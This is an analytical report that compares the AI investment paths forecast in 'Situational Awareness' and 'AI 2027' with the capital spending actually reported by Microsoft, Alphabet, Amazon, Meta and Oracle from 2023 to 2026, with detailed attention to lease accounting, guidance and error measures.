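# AI scenario capital-spending forecasts compared with what the largest cloud companies spent, 2024–2026

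## Capital spending, AI scenarios and how a spending forecast is scored

Capital spending, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment. At the largest operators of data centres, it has grown by about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Several widely read AI scenarios, which are year-by-year narratives of how the technology might develop, gave or implied figures for this kind of spending before it happened. Those figures can now be compared with company accounts, although the two do not measure quite the same thing.

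### The companies and their accounts

Hyperscalers are the largest operators of data centres. Here the term covers Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and "the four" means all of these except Oracle. They are a reasonable yardstick because they own most AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the five held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not cover every owner.

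AI investment is all spending worldwide on chips, data centres and power for AI, and it only partly overlaps with hyperscaler capex. Hyperscaler capex includes spending unrelated to AI, such as a new Amazon delivery depot, and excludes AI data centres built by smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Readers cannot simply subtract the unrelated spending, because the five companies do not disclose what portion of their capex goes to AI.

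Companies count capital spending differently, mainly in how they handle finance leases, which are long leases that the accounts treat much like purchases. Epoch AI found that the figures Microsoft gives on earnings calls include new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta includes the principal it repays on finance leases, while Alphabet and Oracle report only cash purchases. To get a consistent series, Epoch added cash purchases and new finance leases from the companies' regulatory filings. It left out operating leases, which are closer to ordinary renting, so it says its series understates what the companies put into capacity.

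Guidance, consensus estimates and purchase commitments all concern future spending, and none of them is capex yet. Guidance is a company's public statement of what it expects to spend in a coming period. In February 2026, for example, the four companies together expected to spend around $650 billion that year, according to a Bloomberg calculation in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Later guidance has superseded that figure. A consensus estimate is the average of financial analysts' published forecasts for a company. A purchase commitment is a signed promise to buy in future years. It can be very large and still add nothing to capex until the company takes delivery or pays.

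### Why scenario writers count dollars

Capital spending matters to AI scenarios because it buys computing power, or compute. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* divides AI progress into more compute and better algorithms, and attributes about half of current progress to the algorithms. Most of the rest has to come from buying hardware. Without that spending, the large training runs the scenario depends on would happen later or not at all.

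Converting dollars to compute usually involves the H100-equivalent, a unit that expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses this unit to estimate the cost of GPT-4's cluster, the group of linked chips that trained the model. He takes the cluster to be equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, prices each at about $25,000, and assumes that chips make up half the cost, with buildings, power, cooling and staff making up the rest. That gives $500 million. The often-cited figure of $100 million is roughly the price of renting the chips for the training run alone. Aschenbrenner objects that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months, and that a developer also needs compute for experiments and failed runs.

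The amount of compute a dollar buys changes over time, however. Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, projected that the full cost of owning one H100-equivalent would halve between 2024 and 2026. A scenario could therefore be right about spending and wrong about compute, or the reverse. Dean's and Epoch's counts of H100-equivalents may also differ, because *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) converts chips using a measure called total processing performance, whereas Epoch uses each chip's highest rate of 8-bit operations.

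### Two works with yearly figures

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argues that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. His chapter on money includes a table of total world AI investment for every second year from 2024 to 2030, and he writes that the total could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over more and more of its research, and then splits into two endings, one where the company races on and one where it slows down. In both endings, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives only after the split. Dean's *Compute Forecast*, one of the scenario's supplements,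 includes yearly figures for worldwide spending on AI data centres from 2023 to 2027.

A stated path consists of yearly spending figures that the author published, as in these two works. An implied path is one the reader has to calculate because the scenario gives only, say, the cost of one very large cluster or the computing power of one model. An error in an implied path may come from the reader's arithmetic as much as from the scenario.

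### Forecast, scenario and extrapolation

Climate research already has definitions for this vocabulary. The *Working Group II* volume on climate impacts from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines a projection as any description of the future and the pathway leading to it, and a forecast as a projection that someone has labelled "most likely". In the same volume, a scenario is a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, and is explicitly not a forecast. The IPCC (2007) added that scenarios have no assigned likelihoods. A conditional scenario describes what would follow if certain assumptions held. An illustrative extrapolation carries a trend forward to show where it leads, whether or not the author believes it will continue.

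The AI works do not fit neatly into these categories. Kokotajlo, speaking to Lawfare, called *AI 2027* a "scenario forecast", which is close to a contradiction under the IPCC's definitions. He said the team wrote down, at each point, its best guess of what would most likely happen next. His co-author Eli Lifland qualified this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that the aim was to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Lifland said the timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that his median had moved later by the time of publication. Aschenbrenner's table carries the label "rough back-of-the-envelope", which suggests an extrapolation. But he also calls the growth rate behind it his best guess and writes that the scale-up "is happening", so he endorses the trend.

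There is a precedent in energy statistics for scoring scenarios against actual figures. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) describes its annual projections as what may happen given its model's assumptions, not what will happen, but it still compares them with history. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2015) says this is done to show how past projections relate to actual energy indicators, to enable trend analysis and to inform improvements. The review by the EIA (2025) also covers side cases. It found, for instance, that coal consumption differed more from the projections in many of the cases that assumed high economic growth. Such a miss may reflect a condition that never came about, so scoring a conditional forecast requires checking the condition as well as the number.

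Before 2027, the spending forecast in *AI 2027* hardly depends on the scenario, so the years that can now be scored are those in which it is most like an ordinary forecast. Dean calls the sections on compute production and distribution "relatively informed and independent" of the scenario, and the spending row is in the production section. Most of the later sections depend far more on the scenario's rapid gains in capability. Lifland recalled that the team made the compute forecasts early and more or less copied them into the narrative. *AI 2027* also describes its account of 2025 and 2026 as relying heavily on straight-line extrapolation, including of compute.

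The useful measure of a spending forecast is how far off it was and in which direction, because spending lies on a continuous scale where an exact hit is close to impossible for anyone. This answers Lifland's objection that a wrong detail in a long scenario proves little, since any specific detail is unlikely to come true. He recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the story assigns to its AIs. Both tables print a single value for each year without a range of probabilities, so nobody can test whether the authors were overconfident.

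### Four measures

Write F for the forecast in a given year, A for the outcome and C for the capex of the hyperscalers in that year.

**Log error** = ln(F / A)

The log error is the natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome. Zero means the forecast was exact, and a negative value means it was too low. Forecasts that are too low or too high by the same factor get scores of the same size. A forecast of half the outcome scores −0.69 and a forecast of double the outcome scores +0.69, whereas their percentage errors are −50% and +100%. Close to zero, the log error is roughly the percentage error, so −0.05 means the forecast was about 5% too low.

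**Growth factor** = value in the later year / value in the earlier year

Comparing the yearly growth factor in the forecast with the one in actual spending separates an error in the growth rate from an error in the starting level. Over a gap of n years, the yearly factor is the nth root of the total growth factor. Where a forecast skips a year, as Aschenbrenner's does, the missing value, assuming steady growth, is the square root of the product of the values for the years before and after it.

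**Lead or lag** = ln(A / F) / ln(g)

Here g is the path's yearly growth factor. The result is how many years the outcome is ahead of the path (positive) or behind it (negative), at the path's own growth rate.

**Break-even share** = F / C

The break-even share is the fraction of hyperscaler capex that would have to count as AI investment for the forecast to be exactly right. The true fraction is unknown, but readers can compare the break-even share with their own estimate. A higher estimate implies that the forecast was too low. A forecast with a break-even share above 100% can still be right, because AI investment also includes spending by other buyers.

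The following figures are invented, in billions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario's forecast of AI investment | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Actual AI investment | 110 | 250 | 2.27 |
| Actual hyperscaler capex | 250 | 400 | 1.60 |

Against actual AI investment in year 2, the log error is ln(200 / 250), or −0.22. The lead is ln(250 / 200) / ln(2), or 0.32 years, so actual investment was about four months ahead of the scenario. A critic who used total capex as the outcome instead would get a log error of −0.69 and a lead of a full year, which would make the scenario look far too cautious. The same critic would find the scenario too aggressive on growth, because it had spending double while capex rose by only 60%. The break-even share is 200 / 400, or 50%. Actual AI investment was 62.5% of capex, and ln(50 / 62.5) is also −0.22.

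A miss expressed as a lead or lag looks smaller when the forecast path is steeper. On a path that grows by only 20% a year, the same log error of −0.22 would be a lead of nearly fifteen months.

Earlier assessments of these works used other methods. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that reality moves as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It estimated that progress across the scenario's quantitative predictions was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, with compute growth mostly on pace. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) revised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. The project uses the multiplier to adjust its forecasts, which is convenient, but calculating it requires knowing the starting values. In the update, the project acknowledges this problem for one metric,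 the speed-up that AI gives to software research, because it had since lowered its estimate of the starting value. The starting level of AI investment is also uncertain, which is one reason to report level and growth separately.

The forum post *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the capex prediction in *Situational Awareness* "On track (exceeded)". That may be right, but the grade comes without a number, so a reader cannot tell how far spending exceeded the prediction or which spending total the grader meant.

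### Which years count

The comparison stops in early December 2026, so it uses complete accounts for 2024 and 2025, and three reported quarters plus guidance for 2026. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, but its quarters match calendar quarters. Oracle's year ends in May, so its quarters don't match, and Epoch assigns each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. For example, Oracle's quarter from September to November 2025 counts as the last quarter of 2025.

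Some years are a harder test of foresight than others. Aschenbrenner published his figure for 2024 when the year was almost half over. When Dean wrote in April 2025, 2024 was over and Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had already announced their 2025 spending plans. The first demanding year for *AI 2027* is therefore 2026, and its outcome is still provisional. That uncertainty is tolerable. If the fourth quarter makes up 30% of the year's spending and comes in 10% above guidance, the annual total rises by 3% and the log error shifts by about 0.03.

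## What the five companies spent from 2023 to 2026

The five companies spent about $157 billion on capital assets (capex) in 2023 and about $445 billion in 2025, and their guidance implies roughly $815 billion for 2026. The table shows capex by calendar year, in billions of dollars. It uses each company's own measure of capex because the figures for the last quarter of 2026 come from company guidance, which uses that measure.

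| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First three quarters of 2026 | Full year 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 48 | 78 | 128 | 179 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 132 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 118 | about 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 86 | 135–145 |
| The four | 150 | 245 | 410 | 515 | 720–740 |
| Oracle | 7 | 11 | 35 | 64 | about 85 |
| All five | 157 | 256 | 445 | 579 | about 815 |

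Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. The amounts for 2023 to 2025 are the companies' reported results. Microsoft's are sums of the quarterly capex it announces on earnings calls. The nine-month figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of spending by these three and Microsoft. *Follow the CAPEX* lists $131.95 billion for Alphabet, $85.83 billion for Meta and over $515 billion for the four together, which leaves about $179 billion for Amazon. That Amazon figure includes finance leases and the guidance beside it does not, so the two are not strictly comparable.

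Fitzgerald writes that the four companies spent 84% as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024, which provides a check on the table's earlier columns. They spent about $210 billion in the third quarter, so their 2024 total should be about $250 billion, 2% more than in the table. Most of that gap comes from Amazon, as explained below.

Oracle's capex is on course to be about twelve times as high in 2026 as in 2023, while Microsoft's and Amazon's will be between four and five times as high. Oracle made up 4% of the five companies' total in 2023 and will make up about 10% in 2026, so a total that excludes Oracle grows more slowly.

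### Leases and payment dates

Suppose each company took on a finance lease for a data centre, with $10 billion of principal to repay evenly over ten years. Microsoft would count the full $10 billion in capex when the lease began. Meta would count $1 billion a year as it repaid the principal. Alphabet and Oracle would count nothing, and Amazon would also leave the lease out of its guidance, which covers only cash purchases. If the contract were an operating lease, none of the five would count it.

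Payment dates add a smaller difference. A company may receive servers in one quarter and pay for them in the next, and Microsoft counts them on arrival. Its figures for 2026, in billions of dollars, show both effects:

| | Capex | New finance leases | Cash paid for property and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 31.9 | 4.7 | 30.9 |
| April–June | 41.0 | 5.6 | 35.8 |
| July–September | 45.2 | 7.4 | 39.4 |
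| Total | 118.1 | 17.7 | 106.1 |

Microsoft's finance leases came to $17.7 billion, but its cash payments were only $12 billion below its capex. The $5.7 billion difference comes from the time between receiving goods and paying for them, which Microsoft said in April had partly offset the leases.

Microsoft's capex exceeded its cash payments by much more in 2025 than in 2026, at $118 billion compared with about $83 billion in 2025. Its cash flow statement therefore shows lower spending than the capex figures in both years, and faster growth in 2026.

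### Financial years that end in May and June

Microsoft's financial year 2026 ran from July 2025 to June 2026. Its capex was $34.9 billion in the first quarter (Directions on Microsoft, 2025) and about $145 billion for the full year. The full-year figure is well above the $118 billion for calendar 2025 and about 15% below the $170 billion that Microsoft expects for calendar 2026. Regrouping the quarters by calendar year removes the mismatch between financial and calendar years.

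Oracle's accounts need an approximation. With Epoch's matching of quarters, Oracle's "2026" runs from December 2025 to November 2026. Its results for September to November are not out yet, so the $85 billion in the table is an estimate with three parts:

- **December 2025 to May 2026: $35.2 billion.** In its release for the year to May 2026, Oracle (2026) reported operating cash flow of $32.0 billion and free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, so capex was $55.7 billion. Of that, about $20.5 billion fell between June and November 2025 and belongs to calendar 2025.
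- **June to August 2026: $28.5 billion.** This figure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Oracle had spent $8.5 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026) reported.
- **September to November 2026: about $21 billion.** Oracle expects capex of $90–95 billion for the year to May 2027, according to Holloway (2026), in *Oracle Q1 Results*. After the first quarter, that leaves $61.5–66.5 billion for the other three, or roughly $21 billion each.

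The last part is the weakest, because Oracle may not spend evenly. If it spent as much from September to November as it did in the previous quarter, its total for 2026 would be about $92 billion.

Treating Oracle's financial year as a calendar year would cause a much bigger error. Oracle spent $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, about $20 billion more than in calendar 2025 and about $30 billion less than it will probably spend in calendar 2026.

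Oracle also reports a lower, net figure. Some of its AI customers pay in advance for the chips in their contracts, or supply the chips themselves. Oracle said in June that such hardware came to $75 billion across its large AI contracts. Its net cash outlay on capex for the year to May 2026 was $48 billion, which reflects about $8 billion of prepayments and timing effects (MarketBeat, 2026). Oracle expects a net outlay of no more than $70 billion for the year to May 2027, according to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's account of the September earnings call. The table uses the gross figures because Oracle still buys the servers that customers finance in advance. Neither the gross nor the net figures include chips that customers supply, so Oracle operates more hardware than its capex suggests.

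### Amazon's warehouses and incentives

Amazon is the only one of the five with a large delivery business, and its capex includes warehouses and vehicles as well as servers. Fitzgerald puts capex for its cloud division, AWS, at $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 65%. He himself gives the share as over 73%, which would fit a smaller company total, perhaps one without finance leases. These figures put about 27% to 35% of Amazon's spending that quarter outside AWS. That share used to be far larger, as AWS has averaged 44% of Amazon's capex over the past ten years.

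The table includes Amazon's warehouse spending because the company's guidance covers its whole business. The totals therefore overstate data centre spending in every year, most of all in the early years, and somewhat understate its growth. The next section covers the separate estimate of how much of the spending is for AI.

Amazon bought $83.0 billion of property and equipment in 2024, or $77.7 billion net of the roughly $5.3 billion it received from property sales and incentives. In 2025 it bought about $132 billion gross, or about $128 billion net. The table uses the net figures, which Amazon calls "cash CapEx" in its guidance. Fitzgerald's total for 2024 is higher because he doesn't subtract the sales and incentives, and he adds finance leases.

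### Why published totals disagree

Published totals for hyperscaler capex run from about $241 billion to $254 billion for 2024, and from about $410 billion to $443 billion for 2025. The choices described above are enough to produce a spread of this size. The following totals, in billions of dollars, all come from the same company accounts:

| Companies and measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies, cash purchases only | 239 | 412 |
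| The four, own measures | 245 | 410 |
| Five companies, own measures | 256 | 445 |
| Five companies, own measures, Amazon gross | 261 | 449 |

Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the low total for 2024, $241 billion, along with $154 billion for 2023 and $416 billion for 2025. Vanguard doesn't name the companies or the measure, but all three figures are within about 1% of the five companies' cash purchases. The other published totals fit the companies' own measures. The $410 billion total matches the four companies without Oracle, and the $254 billion and $443 billion totals are both within 1% of the total for all five. These matches are inferred from the arithmetic, and a different combination of choices could give similar numbers.

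Oracle added only $11 billion to the total in 2024 but $35 billion in 2025. Microsoft's finance leases and payment timing made a difference of about $20 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. A growth rate can therefore be badly wrong if one year's figure is from a cash series for five companies and the next year's is from a lease-inclusive series for four. An increase from $241 billion to $410 billion is 70% growth, while an increase from $241 billion to $443 billion is 84%. On a consistent measure, the five companies' capex grew by 72% to 74%.

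### How guidance for 2026 moved

Guidance for the four rose from over $640 billion in January 2026 to $720–740 billion in October. Fitzgerald's record of the changes, in billions of dollars, is as follows:

| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
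| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

About $30 billion of this rise came from replacing the estimate Fitzgerald had to make for Microsoft in January with Microsoft's own figure, not from any company changing its plans. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta did raise their guidance. The midpoint of their combined range rose 11%, from $505 billion to $560 billion, and nearly all of that increase came by July.

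Two independent sources support the October figures. *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same range for every company, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft.

The four companies would have to spend between $205 billion and $225 billion in the last quarter to land inside the range. They spent just over $210 billion in the third, 84% more than a year earlier, so the total looks within reach. Alphabet and Meta look less likely to reach their individual ranges. Alphabet would have to raise its spending from $51 billion in the third quarter to between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth, and Meta from $35 billion to between $49 billion and $59 billion. If their spending rose only as fast as it did in the third quarter, by 14% and 12% respectively,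 they would end the year a combined $25 billion or so below the midpoints of their ranges.

Amazon, by contrast, spent $179 billion in the first nine months, which leaves about $41 billion for the fourth quarter under its guidance of $220 billion in cash spending. That would be roughly half of what it spent in the third quarter. Either Amazon's spending is about to fall sharply, or its total with finance leases will end the year well above $220 billion. The latter seems more likely, at least in part, because Amazon also says it will spend more in 2027. If its fourth quarter matched its third, its total with leases would be about $258 billion.

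### Microsoft's three figures for 2026

Microsoft put its capital spending for January to December 2026 at $190 billion in April, $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. The three figures do not all use the same accounting.

The first figure included about $25 billion for higher component prices, so roughly an eighth of it reflected dearer hardware and not additional hardware.

The cut to $175 billion resulted from an accounting change. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would assume its data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15. A lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's useful life, and many companies set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building assumed to last 15 years, but only 60% if the building is assumed to last 25. Many of Microsoft's future leases will therefore be operating leases, which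 will not count towards capex. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that apart from this effect the company's investment plans for calendar 2026 had not changed.

*微软破局“AI烧钱恐慌”！Q4业绩全线超预期* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site 金融界, misreads the move from $190 billion to $175 billion as a cut to guidance for the 2027 financial year (July 2026 to June 2027) and says the cut eased investors' fears about excessive AI spending. Microsoft gave no dollar figure for that year on the call, and Hood said only that capex would grow.

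The last cut came from late deliveries to Microsoft. In July, the company expected to spend over $50 billion between July and September, but it spent $45.2 billion because some capacity from other companies did not arrive on time, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The delayed deliveries, and the roughly $5 billion in spending, have moved into the first half of 2027. Microsoft still expects to spend over $50 billion in the last quarter of the year, and Hood said on the same call that demand still exceeded supply.

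The table uses $170 billion for Microsoft's 2026 capex, the figure the company will report. Under its 2025 accounting, the figure would be about $185 billion, because the new assumed useful lives of its buildings removed about $15 billion. The difference is about 2% of the five companies' total.

### What the companies have said about 2027

Guidance for 2027 is mostly qualitative. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as expecting to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet as expecting capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate between January and June 2027 because of processors, higher memory and storage costs, and the deliveries that slipped from 2026. Meta has committed to lease payments on jointly owned data centres in Texas and Louisiana, but these start in 2028 and 2029 and will not affect 2027.

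Oracle's guidance of $90–95 billion for the year to May 2027 is the only dollar figure from the five companies that reaches into 2027. Oracle spent an unusually large $28.5 billion in the first quarter of that year but left the guidance unchanged in September, which implies that it will spend less per quarter, on average, over the remaining three. It may have brought some purchases forward, or the guidance may prove too low.

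Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry agrees to slow down. That would be about 37% more than in 2026, the slowest growth since 2023.

### The reference series

The comparisons in later sections use the five companies' total capex, as each company measures it, with Microsoft's and Oracle's quarters regrouped into calendar years. The 2026 total is the sum of $730 billion, the midpoint of the October guidance for the other four companies, and the $85 billion estimate for Oracle.

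| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 157 | 256 | 445 | 815 |
| Growth factor | – | 1.63 | 1.74 | 1.83 |
| The four | 150 | 245 | 410 | 730 |
| Growth factor | – | 1.64 | 1.67 | 1.78 |

Other reasonable ways of counting change the total by no more than 10% in either direction. Counting only cash purchases, with Amazon's figure net of incentives, lowers the five companies' total by 5% in 2023, 9% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Adding new finance leases at every company, as Epoch does, raises the total, which is why Epoch's figure for 2025 is closer to $500 billion.

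The 2026 total is uncertain mainly because of the fourth quarter. If Alphabet and Meta fell short as described above, the total would be about $790 billion. If Amazon and Oracle instead matched their third-quarter spending, and Amazon's finance leases were included, it would be about $860 billion. Vanguard's chart shows $777 billion for the year, part of which must be a forecast. All three totals are within 10% of $815 billion.

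The band corresponds to a log error of about 0.10, the error measure used in the previous section. A forecast that misses the series by less than this amount could be exactly right on another defensible measure of spending.

The growth factors are more reliable than the levels because a consistent measure has much of the same error each year, except in years when the accounting or the use of leases changes. For cash purchases alone, the factors would be about 1.56 for 2024, 1.75 for 2025 and 1.9 for 2026. Growth sped up in both 2025 and 2026 on either measure. Over the three years, the five companies' capex grew by an average factor of 1.73 a year, which is the rate to compare with each scenario's growth.

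## How much of that spending is AI investment

Worldwide AI investment was probably about $240 billion in 2024 and $490 billion in 2025, and it is on course for about $890 billion in 2026. These totals are close to the five companies' capex for the same years ($256 billion, $445 billion and $815 billion), but only because AI hardware purchases by other companies and governments roughly offset the part of the five companies' capex that is unrelated to AI. Both amounts are uncertain, so each year's estimate should include a range as well as a central figure.

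### AI servers as a share of capex

The market research firm Omdia estimated what the largest US buyers spent on AI servers in 2024. Dean compared those estimates with each company's total capex in his supplement to *AI 2027*, in billions of dollars:

| | AI servers, 2024 | Total capex, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 31 | 56 | 55% |
| Google | 22 | 52 | 42% |
| Amazon | 26 | 78 | 33% |
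| Meta | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| The four | 99 | 226 | 44% |

Dean's total for Microsoft is about $20 billion below the company's own capex figure and fits its cash purchases. Using Microsoft's figure lowers the AI share of its spending from 55% to 41%, and the share for the four companies combined from 44% to 40%.

These percentages understate AI's share of capex because AI servers also need buildings, cooling and power equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure capex on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres, according to the earnings call that Fitzgerald quotes. If AI spending in 2024 had roughly the same split, the four companies' $99 billion of AI servers would mean about $152 billion of AI investment, or 62% of their capex.

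Alphabet's 2026 split is weak evidence of how four companies divided their spending in 2024. The 65% includes networking equipment and ordinary servers. Companies also pay for a building before they fill it, so a fast-growing company's spending on buildings partly reflects the servers it will buy later.

However, unit costs give a similar ratio. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs Global Institute study, lists the costs behind its model of AI construction. An Nvidia Rubin chip with its share of the server costs $80,500 and draws 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 kilowatts with cooling and other overheads. At $15 million per megawatt, the data centre space for that chip costs $54,000. Lee and Greenbaum assume that 15% of the space needed in 2026 already exists, which lowers the average to about $46,000. New power supply adds $9,000. Hardware makes up about 59% of the total, or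 64% if the power company pays for the new supply.

### How the AI share has grown

Omdia's estimates cover only 2024, so the share for later years needs another source. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) describes subtracting what the hyperscalers spent in 2022 and treating the rest as AI investment. The bank's equity analysts believe that nearly all the growth in capex since 2022 has gone to AI.

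That rule is too strict for 2024. Using the 2023 total of $157 billion in place of the 2022 total leaves only $99 billion for AI. The four companies spent that much on AI servers alone, so nothing would be left for buildings. They must have moved part of their existing budgets to AI as well as spending more.

Starting from the 2024 estimate avoids this problem. If 62% of the five companies' capex that year was for AI, about $97 billion was for everything else. Holding that $97 billion constant puts their AI investment at about $348 billion in 2025 and $718 billion in 2026, or 78% and 88% of their capex.

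The 88% is probably too high, mainly because of Amazon. Fitzgerald describes capex at Google, Meta and Microsoft as overwhelmingly for data centres, but 27% to 35% of Amazon's in the third quarter of 2026, or $21 billion to $28 billion, was outside its cloud division. Four such quarters would use up most or all of the $97 billion that the 88% figure leaves for non-AI spending at all five companies, and that sum also has to cover their ordinary servers.

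### Buyers outside the five

Epoch AI estimates that owners outside the five companies held about 29% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Their share of new spending was probably a little smaller, because the five companies' share of capacity had been rising, although Epoch's data omit some owners.

Few of the other buyers publish comparable accounts. Some of the largest are:

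- **CoreWeave.** The specialist cloud company plans capex of $37–39 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*.
- **xAI.** Elon Musk's AI company spent about $7 billion on AI servers in 2024 and announced around $30 billion for 2025, in Dean's account. The second figure was a plan, and it excludes buildings.
- **Chinese buyers.** The market research firm IDC counted $7.8 billion of AI servers and storage sold in China in the first quarter of 2026, in IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026). That is about $31 billion a year, or nearly $50 billion with buildings.
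- **Gulf governments.** State-backed projects there have driven rapid growth, but from a very low base. Sales in the whole of the Middle East and Africa rose more than sixfold in a year and still reached only $1.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026).

If xAI has kept to its 2025 plan, CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese buyers together spend roughly $130 billion a year, including buildings. That is about half of what a 29% share would imply for 2026.

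Much of the remainder comes from organisations that run AI on their own equipment. IDC found that cloud and other shared facilities accounted for 84% of AI hardware spending in the second quarter of 2025 (IDC, 2025) and over 86% in the third (Fernandez, 2026). The other 14% to 16% would be about $75 billion of hardware in 2026.

Lists of large operators miss these buyers. *Webscale Market Tracker, 3Q25* put capex at about $450 billion in the year to September 2025 for a group that includes the five and Apple. In the next edition, sold by GII, the total passed $500 billion. That edition also covers Alibaba, Tencent, CoreWeave and the cloud company Nebius. Since the five spent $445 billion in 2025, the other companies on the list together spent at least $55 billion on AI and everything else.

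Regional sales figures cannot separate the largest cloud companies' AI spending from that of other buyers, because they record where the hardware goes and not who owns it. AI hardware sales in Western Europe were $5.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but some of those servers may belong to Microsoft or Amazon.

IEEE ComSoc (2025) notes that hyperscaler capex plans do not include OpenAI, which had intended to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres. But OpenAI rents much of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle, whose capex already includes the servers, so adding OpenAI's rent to their capex would count the same hardware twice.

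Alphabet's chip sales create the opposite problem because this AI hardware never enters its capex. Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, and keeps unsold systems in inventory. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A worldwide total should include these systems when a customer buys them.

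### Meta's part-owned data centres

Leases can also cause a worldwide total to count a single data centre twice or omit it, as could happen with Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas. Meta will lease both sites once they are ready. It owns 20% of each, while funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the Louisiana campus and funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of the Texas one. Meta (2025) puts the cost of the Louisiana campus at about $27 billion, and Meta (2026) puts the Texas one at about $14 billion. Both figures cover buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment.

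If Meta signed a finance lease for the whole Louisiana campus and counted it in capex, as Microsoft does with such leases, a worldwide total could count the same buildings twice. The joint venture's construction would add $27 billion, and Meta's capex could add nearly as much again when the lease began.

Meta's actual arrangement in Louisiana avoids this because it uses operating leases, which do not count towards capex. The leases initially run for four years, with options to extend. However, the five companies' total capex then omits the outside investors' 80% share of the two projects, about $33 billion. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's own 20%, about $8 billion, will appear in its capex.

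A smaller amount could still be counted twice. Meta agreed to hand over about $2.3 billion of land and unfinished construction to the Texas venture. Meta had probably already included the construction in its own capex, and the project's $14 billion includes it too.

Meta also keeps some of the financial risk. If it leaves the Texas campus within 16 years and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, which starts at about $13 billion and falls over time, Meta may have to pay the difference. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that a similar guarantee was crucial to lenders for the Louisiana data center, and describes how the venture keeps the debt off Meta's books.

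The simplest way to avoid both errors is to count construction once, when someone pays for it, and ignore the lease. For this reason, Goldman Sachs excludes finance leases where it can. Finance leases make little difference to the reference series, because Microsoft's new ones were about 3% of the five companies' capex in the first nine months of 2026.

### Why commitments are not capex

Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), more than four times the roughly $200 billion of capex it expects for the year. The commitments cover chips and servers, most of which will eventually become capex, as well as electricity and video rights, which will not. Some run past 2031.

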